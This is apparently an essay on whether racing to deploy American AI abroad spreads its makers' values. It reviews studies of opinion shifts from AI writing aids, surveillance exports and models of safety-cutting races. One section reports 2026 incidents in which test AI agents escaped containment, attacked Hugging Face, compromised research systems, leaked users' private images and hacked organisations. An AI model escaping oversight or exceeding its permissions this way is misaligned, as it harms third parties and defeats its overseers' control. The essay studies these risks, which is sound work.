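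Writing assistants can have a similar effect. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

Researchers at Cornell University followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in education while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of them. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted. Reading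 the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the result.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand so they could measure how much each person's opinions changed. They also warned some participants that the assistant was biased, but the warning made no difference. Most people who saw biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced. The researchers did not test whether the new opinions lasted.

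Warnings work better when people know they are in an argument. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale, and by 0.86 points among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Those people wrote more and argued back more, but most of the effect remained.

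A Taiwanese user who asks DeepSeek about Taiwan's status will probably be on guard against propaganda, but might not be when an assistant suggests the next phrase of an email. Slanted wording in routine tasks could therefore influence users more than open propaganda does.

### What short experiments cannot show

A person who uses an assistant for ten years might have thousands of conversations with it. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect on opinions. If one conversation produces a lasting shift of 1.9 points in an opinion, ten on the same subject would probably shift it by less than 19, because the tenth would probably repeat arguments from the first nine and add very little.

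Experiments may also exaggerate the influence of AI, because participants are paid to focus on one chatbot for 15 minutes. Outside the laboratory, people can end the chat, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that most effects of a single chatbot conversation on political hostility had weakened by a second survey, and notes that committed partisans may never seek out such a conversation.

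Chat records kept over several years are more realistic, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that companies own much of this data and that the records alone cannot show whether the AI caused a change. A user whose questions become more conservative may have been influenced by the model, or may just have grown older. A better test would randomly assign thousands of people in one country an American or a Chinese assistant and survey them for several years. Until somebody runs one, the claim that years of use change people's values rests mostly on extrapolation.

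### Writing more like an American

People can change how they express themselves without changing what they believe. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model often suggested pizza or sushi when people wrote about food, and Christmas when they wrote about festivals.

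The AI's suggestions made up about 53% of the text in Indians' essays, compared with 42% in Americans', and Indians also edited the suggestions in more of their essays. With AI, essays became more alike within each country, and the Indians' writing moved towards American styles. Some Indians began to describe their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might.

The experiment was small, with only 24 Indians in the group that wrote without AI. Some of the convergence was also almost automatic, since the same model wrote about half the words. Someone who accepts "pizza" to finish a paid task sooner hasn't necessarily stopped preferring biryani. But people do a lot of ordinary writing in a hurry too, and if millions of them accept the same phrases, what they publish will become more alike whatever they think privately.

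This effect could plausibly spread American norms, but it may not require American AI. Chinese models also gave fairly American answers to moral questions, so an assistant built on Qwen might suggest pizza too. If so, Indian users would move towards Western styles whichever country deployed its AI first.

### Feedback loops between models and users

AI could also narrow the range of people's opinions by learning its users' views and repeating them back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes this with a mathematical model in which an AI and its users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user gathers some evidence. The AI combines the users' beliefs and tells them the result, they adjust their beliefs, and the AI learns from them again. The users don't realise that the AI's answer already includes their earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and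 become too confident.

Suppose the AI gives each user's belief a weight of *a*, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of *b*, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If there are *n* users, each trip from the AI to the users and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

*n* × *a* × *b*.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.08, the product is 0.64, so the recycled confidence shrinks on every trip and new evidence eventually corrects any mistake. With both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44. The recycled confidence then grows by 44% on every trip while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything the users learn later. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group never settles on the truth whenever the product is above 1.

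Even tiny weights can add up across a popular chatbot's hundreds of millions of users, but they don't make this kind of lock-in certain, because the weights may shrink as the number of users grows. If the AI simply averaged its users' beliefs, each user would get a weight of 1/*n*, and the product would equal *b*. Lock-in would then happen only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

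The model also gives little support to the idea that AI spreads its maker's values, because in it the users' own early opinion becomes fixed. An American AI that learned mainly from Indian users would drift towards Indian views. The maker's country would matter more if most of the people whose feedback shaped the AI lived there, as might happen if a company trained it at home and then sold it abroad.

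Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 users, each played by a small OpenAI model, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four topics from a Reddit debating forum. On every topic, the users' views converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about humans, because copies of one language model may agree with each other more easily than people do.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence from real people that AI can reinforce a bias. In one experiment, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. But judging faces in a laboratory is very different from holding a political opinion.

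To study ordinary use, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart they were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5.

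They also checked whether the trend changed when OpenAI replaced a model with a newer version, since the newer version would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, variety began to fall faster after all three updates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence, which seems right, because what people type into a chatbot also depends on what they use it for. Someone who starts using GPT-4 mainly for tax questions will mention fewer moral ideas even if they still hold as many as before.

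### Facial recognition and the power of the state

The best evidence that AI adoption changes how a country works comes from surveillance. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, covers 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries. Chinese companies had made the most deals for facial recognition, about 200, followed by American companies with about 130.

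Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI or for China's other advanced technologies. After governments bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, their countries' elections tended to become less fair, less peaceful and less credible. Elections seemed to worsen in a similar way after purchases of American surveillance AI, although that estimate was less precise.

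It is hard to tell how much of the decline the cameras caused. A frightened government might buy cameras and rig an election in the same year, but could have rigged the election without them. *AI-tocracy*, an earlier study by the same four economists, gives better evidence that the technology reduces protest. Local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and places that had bought more then had fewer protests, even in weather that would normally bring people onto the streets.

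Research on network equipment also suggests that its effect depends heavily on who buys it. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that Huawei's technology in Africa was followed by more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan security officials get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied the report. If it is right, the officials already wanted to spy on Wine, and Huawei's staff gave them the ability to do it.

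So Chinese equipment seems to increase repression mainly under governments already inclined to it. That effect can still be large, because a government that wants to read its opponents' messages is more dangerous when it can. But the equipment doesn't turn a democracy into an autocracy by itself. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted 75 countries that used AI surveillance, including about half of the world's advanced democracies. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32.

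Drexel argues that China's "smart cities", which use cameras, sensors and software to manage a city, spread surveillance designed for authoritarian control. In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026) draws on a different explanation from the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, who call it the "Beijing Effect". They think China promotes its systems, but that many developing countries also seek them out and copy China's data rules because they want more control over their own data. This can mean storing data inside the country and giving the police access to telecom networks. A government that does this adopts part of China's approach along with its technology, but it may have chosen the technology because it already liked the approach.

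### The internet and the Great Firewall

The internet is the best-known case of a technology that spread to a new country without its makers' values. American engineers designed it to pass along data without checking the contents. In 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control it was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall, but China went on to censor it extensively.

China managed to control the internet by filtering international traffic at a small number of gateways run by state-controlled companies. Equipment there can give a false address for a banned website, block the connection, or cut it off when it detects a banned word. The government also made Chinese internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies hired censors. With most big foreign sites blocked, domestic services such as WeChat developed under these rules. According to Drexel,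 China now exports its tools for controlling the internet to other autocracies.

An experiment on China's Great Firewall also shows that sustained exposure to foreign news can change people's political attitudes. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect, because about half the students never used it and few of the others read foreign news. But when the researchers encouraged some students to read foreign news for a few months, many carried on after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge of politics and their attitudes to the government changed, and the changes lasted.

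A defender of the deployment race could fairly reply that AI is different because a model writes the answers, while the internet only carries what other people have written. A government can block ChatGPT, but it cannot easily change the opinions in ChatGPT's answers without OpenAI's help. The maker's values therefore have a better chance of reaching users than the internet engineers' values did, as long as the maker runs the model and the government allows it in.

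Governments can often limit how much a foreign AI company's values influence their citizens. China blocked ChatGPT, and any government can download an open-weight model and retrain it. A company that wants to stay in a market may also agree to a government's demands, as Apple did in 2017 when it removed apps for evading censorship from its Chinese app store. In countries whose governments are determined to censor, local control therefore matters more than where the AI was made. In countries that leave people free to choose, the maker has more influence, but users there can also most easily compare one AI's answers with another's.

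### What an earlier start would change

Adopting an AI sooner mostly means that it starts to influence people's opinions sooner. Suppose people in Kenya use an American assistant from 2026 to 2030 and then switch to a Chinese one. If only a seventh of a conversation's effect is left after several months, by 2031 their recent conversations with the Chinese assistant would probably influence them more than four years with the American one. The American lead would have lasting effects only if the small effects left from each conversation added up, or if the assistant reached people while they were young and still forming their views. Users can also switch models fairly easily, so an early start doesn't guarantee long use.

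An early start might matter more for habits of writing. Text that people write with an assistant ends up on the web, and developers, including rival companies, use it to train later models. The first widely used assistants could therefore influence how the AI systems that replace them write. By the same reasoning, though, much of this influence has already happened, because ChatGPT had little competition in 2023.

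Russia's internet shows that early openness can delay state control without preventing it. By the time the government tried to censor heavily, Russia had thousands of internet providers and many links abroad. The government spent two years trying to block the messaging service Telegram, disrupting many unrelated websites, and gave up in 2020. But a 2019 law had already required providers to install filtering equipment that the state could control, and in 2022 the government blocked Facebook and Instagram. Russians had roughly an extra decade of fairly open internet, which was worth having, but it did not make their government more liberal.

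Speed probably matters most for surveillance. A government that can identify protesters may survive a crisis that would otherwise have brought it down, and can then stay in power for decades. Cameras and networks are also much harder to replace than a chatbot. But a faster rollout of American chatbots would not stop a government from buying Chinese cameras. American companies could try to sell it their own cameras first, but if the pattern that Beraja and colleagues found for American exports is real, the country's elections might suffer anyway. To protect those elections, the US government would have to limit what its companies sell to such governments and persuade other suppliers to do the same.

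## Does racing make AI less safe?

The fifth claim in the argument for deploying first is that moving fast does no more harm than good. Critics worry most about safety, because a developer that fears losing may skip tests or release a system it cannot fully control. Mathematical models of AI races mostly support this worry, although in some of them rivals hold back out of self-interest. Since 2025, AI companies have weakened some precautions, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed work on their most advanced models.

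### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
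4. The winner's safety is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its hostility to that rival. A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with a hostility of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

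In one example, two teams have a hostility of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely. This lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is less than the gain, so the team still benefits from cutting safety.

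The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting precautions until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Neither team benefits from the added risk, because each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken complete precautions.

### Rivals, hostility and information

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to four cases. The last case raises the maximum capability from 1 to 4, which makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less.

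| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, hostility 1, skill matters more | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five equal teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

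Lower hostility helps in every case, but the effect of information is more surprising. If both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3, the follower can work out exactly how many precautions it must drop to overtake. Suppose their hostility is 1 and the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just below 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of success, and it values a win by the leader at zero. To stop this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

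In this model, a team with a large lead is more careful, while two evenly matched teams take no precautions. People who want the United States far ahead of China can reasonably cite this result, but the lead improves safety only because the leader gives up some of it to be more careful.

These percentages are not forecasts. They depend on an arbitrary scale for capability, and the model includes only one decision, while real companies make many over several years. The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing to a hated rival, which a government that feared human extinction would dispute.

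### When rivals hold back

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work. In their model, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers.

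A simplified case shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a country will win if it races and lose if it pauses. It values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. If its rival would win safely, pausing is worth 0 and racing is worth

0.85 − 0.15 × *C*,

so the country should pause once it thinks a catastrophe is about six times as bad as winning is good. But if the rival would race with the same 15% risk, pausing is worth −0.15 × *C*. Racing is then better by 0.85 however large *C* is, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this bleak conclusion in a more general model. Fear of a disaster is therefore not enough to stop a country racing. It also has to believe that its own restraint would make the disaster less likely.

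A country with a large lead has some reason to believe this. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, it can pause to improve safety and still probably win. Near parity, both countries race unless they think a catastrophe would be very costly. A pause by the leader can also tempt the follower, who may see its only chance to overtake. (Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.)

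*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that in a simplified AI race, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to how safely their opponent had just behaved. Players in a game risk far less than a company or a country, but the result suggests that one side's lead could make the other side more reckless. The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not capture this danger, because the follower in their model never wins when everyone knows everyone's capability.

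Rivals can also hold each other back if each can see and respond to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both companies' profits. Both companies race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and they pace themselves. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, so the result depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing easier.

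Suppose the profits of two evenly matched companies would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept to the speed of safety research. If being ahead of safety research carries a constant risk, both would be better off keeping to its speed once that risk is above about 5% a year. That is a very high risk for everyone else to accept, but the companies in the model tolerate it because they count only their own lost profits. They would tolerate even more risk if growth were faster.

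*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates rivalry from two other reasons companies rush: they discount future profits, and the danger they create also falls on others. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds that the choice between safe and unsafe development depends on how near the goal is.

Contrary to Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when companies can see each other's new capabilities. If companies can hide them for a while, each can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the older model, teams choose only once, so they can use information only to calculate how many precautions to drop. The newer model is more realistic here because real AI companies can change their plans from month to month. It supports letting outsiders see what companies have built but not yet released.

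### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but some dangerous abilities take time to find. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even so, the clause made some of OpenAI's precautions depend on its rivals' actions, much as in the race models.

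In July 2025, two non-profits gave the leading AI companies poor ratings for how well they had prepared for catastrophic risks, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). Anthropic scored highest in both ratings, with a C+ from the Future of Life Institute and 35 out of 100 from SaferAI.

More recently, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thought new rules would not be enough without a change in the companies' culture. He knew OpenAI's safety work from the inside, but a resignation letter can't show how much of the problem came from competition.

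Anthropic provides the clearest example of a weakened promise. In its 2023 policy, the company committed not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this could have forced Anthropic to pause even while its competitors continued. In February 2026, the company removed its unilateral commitment to pause.

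Anthropic's new policy still requires regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety, and senior executives and the board can block big advances in capability. But Anthropic can change the contents at any time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also points out that the risk reports separate a model's total risk from the risk it adds beyond what other companies' models already create. A company could reasonably care about that difference, since pausing may achieve little if others carry on. But if every company reasoned this way, each could call its contribution small while the total risk kept growing.

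### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards to see how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Thousands of AI agents got out of the closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the website that hosts open-weight models. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut the agents down.

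OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's problem, even though he had a commercial reason to present it as a rival's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, he wrote, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as though this one had happened to it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases that support him. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test,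 and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company.

Four competing companies had the same kind of failure within months, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to keep such agents reliably under control. If the cause were carelessness at OpenAI, customers could switch to a safer supplier, as airlines could when the Comet failed. Racing may not have caused the incidents, since a company with no competitors might also have made mistakes in its tests. But such a company would have had less reason to keep building more capable agents before it understood what had gone wrong.

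### Pauses and delays

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July to improve its security and monitoring. In August it held back some work on an upcoming model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described this as one of the first times a developer had publicly slowed a model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening safeguards.

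Despite the improvements, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorized internet access on 20 September. OpenAI again paused training its most advanced models and stopped running the most capable ones, even internally, until it had fixed and tested its controls. A few days later it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They called for shared limits on capability so that cautious companies would not fall behind. OpenAI had already discussed pausing with Anthropic and Google, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*). Fudenberg and Koh's companies behave in roughly the same way. They become more willing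 to slow down when the risk is higher, but each does better if the other slows down too.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable successors. Smaller-scale research would continue, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

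Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice its old speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still achieve in one year what used to take about 21 months.

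Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects instead that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying training of a new model by more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic decides when the delay ends, and new versions of Claude came out as usual in September and November.

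Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement. The stock was joining important market indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay. It still shows that a company can announce a short delay without its share price collapsing.

An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. Amodei said the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. So companies still show some caution when they compete. They have accepted delays of weeks or months, mostly after a frightening incident or when they had a lead. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether those delays were long enough.

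### What a hasty developer would spread

Failures like these also weaken the claim that AI carries its makers' values. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. If a company sells a system that sometimes ignores instructions in order to reach a goal, its customers get that behaviour, whatever values the company intended. Deploying the system earlier means more people depend on it before anyone finds the fault.

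Suppose a fast release would win an American developer 80% of the world market, with a 70% chance that the system reliably holds the values its developer intended. A slower release would win 60%, with a 95% chance. On average, the fast release would put a well-aligned system in front of 56% of the market (0.8 × 0.7) and the slower one 57% (0.6 × 0.95). The two would spread the intended values about equally, but the fast release is six times as likely to produce a badly aligned system (30% against 5%). These numbers are invented, and a bigger gain in market share would favour the fast release on this measure, which leaves out the harm a badly aligned system could do.

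The objection is stronger for agents than for chatbots. Developers can already control much of what a chatbot says, as Chinese companies do with answers about Taiwan, and an American chatbot that helps people in Kenya with homework is unlikely to carry out an attack. The incidents of 2026 involved agents that worked on long tasks with little supervision, often with weaker safeguards than a released product has. As companies hand more work to agents, they will depend more on alignment they have not yet achieved.

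The danger also comes more from the development race than from the deployment race. The United States could sell models it has already tested to many more countries while slowing the training of new ones. In practice the two races are hard to separate, because customers often want the newest model and their payments help fund the next one. But a government that cares mainly about adoption could support lower prices or better language coverage without asking developers to shorten safety tests.

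### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" as showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. Other companies can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes. When someone turns down a rival to join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the rival why. He writes that after a few people have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

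If he is right, the older race model includes only the drawbacks of safety and omits its competitive benefits. A company with a good reputation for safety may attract better staff and more customers, so cutting precautions would lose it some of the advantage it hoped to gain.

In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and OpenAI later followed its example with the same commitment. Mowshowitz praises these commitments in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but reports that the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

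Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull others along with more force. This is his reason for staying at the front, and it resembles Washington's for staying ahead of China. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also says the strategy still works to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for leading. Anthropic has not always sounded so flexible. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of criticisms that includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

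The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, attacked the strategy in a public statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement begins "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They also criticise it for weakening its earlier commitments. The Center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that Anthropic has pushed recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company by concentrating on AI that writes code, and that it told investors this faster development was strengthening its lead.

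More than 1,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the campaign was backed both by people who want to slow AI down and by people who want faster progress. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor. The signatures therefore show wide distrust of Anthropic but not agreement on what it should do instead.

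Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's success encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. That could be a reasonable trade if the practices were good enough to control superintelligence, but he thinks they fall far short. If so, Anthropic is bringing the danger closer while persuading its rivals to adopt precautions that won't work.

It is hard to measure which effect is larger, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic in it. Without it, other developers might have built coding agents almost as quickly and published less about the risks. But the case for leading depends on the leader being willing to give up its lead when safety requires it. Anthropic has done so for months with Mythos and for weeks with its next model. Amodei says the company would stop altogether if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.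 Since February 2026, however, it has not promised to pause while its competitors continue.

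## What would happen to China's AI if the United States slowed down?

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, though by less. They have far fewer chips, and much of their progress comes from studying American models soon after release. On current estimates, the United States could halve the computing power its developers use, or delay releasing finished models by about six months, and still be ahead, but it would lose its lead if it stopped for a year. These estimates are rough, and new controls on chips and distillation were changing the situation in late 2026.

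### The size of the lead

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lead. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leader's best one today. A government deciding whether to slow down needs to know the forward-looking gap, but published estimates are usually backward-looking because the other kind requires a forecast.

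Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, it found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

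The British government's AI Security Institute used 70 narrow tests to measure AI models' hacking skills. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The American lead looks smallest just after a big Chinese release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but fell to ninth by mid-September as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently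 changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models slightly, and the 18-point gap doesn't translate directly into a lead in months.

Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which leaves out the time a developer had the model beforehand. Anthropic, for example, held Mythos back for about four months, while Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly. An analysis published in December 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds two months to the American lead for this reason. The two months are its author's personal estimate, but it is hard to dispute that the correction should lengthen the American lead.

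### What China gains by staying close

ChinaTalk calls the benefits of staying close behind a leader "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Distillation is the best-known example. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was accusing five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

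Distillation saves so much because American developers now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and similar methods, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and training rewards the ones that work. A distiller gets the successful solutions without spending computing power on the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

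A follower can also wait for prices to fall. Leading developers pay a premium for specialised training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Ideas also leak out through blog posts, job moves and conversations at parties. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite having little public information.

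As mtslive's *America First* points out, some people who oppose slowing down argue both that China would overtake a slower America and that Chinese models have advanced by copying American ones. If the second claim is right, Chinese developers would have less to copy once American developers slowed down, which weakens the first claim.

### Thirteen months of chips, minus six and a half of copying

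ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, which leaves an American lead of 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch AI observed.

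Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). If every doubling is worth the same, each is worth

13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months.

Halving American computing power would shorten the country's lead over China by about 3.25 months. Distillation shortens it by 6.5 months, which is equivalent to two doublings of China's computing power. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit concerned about AI risk, therefore compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

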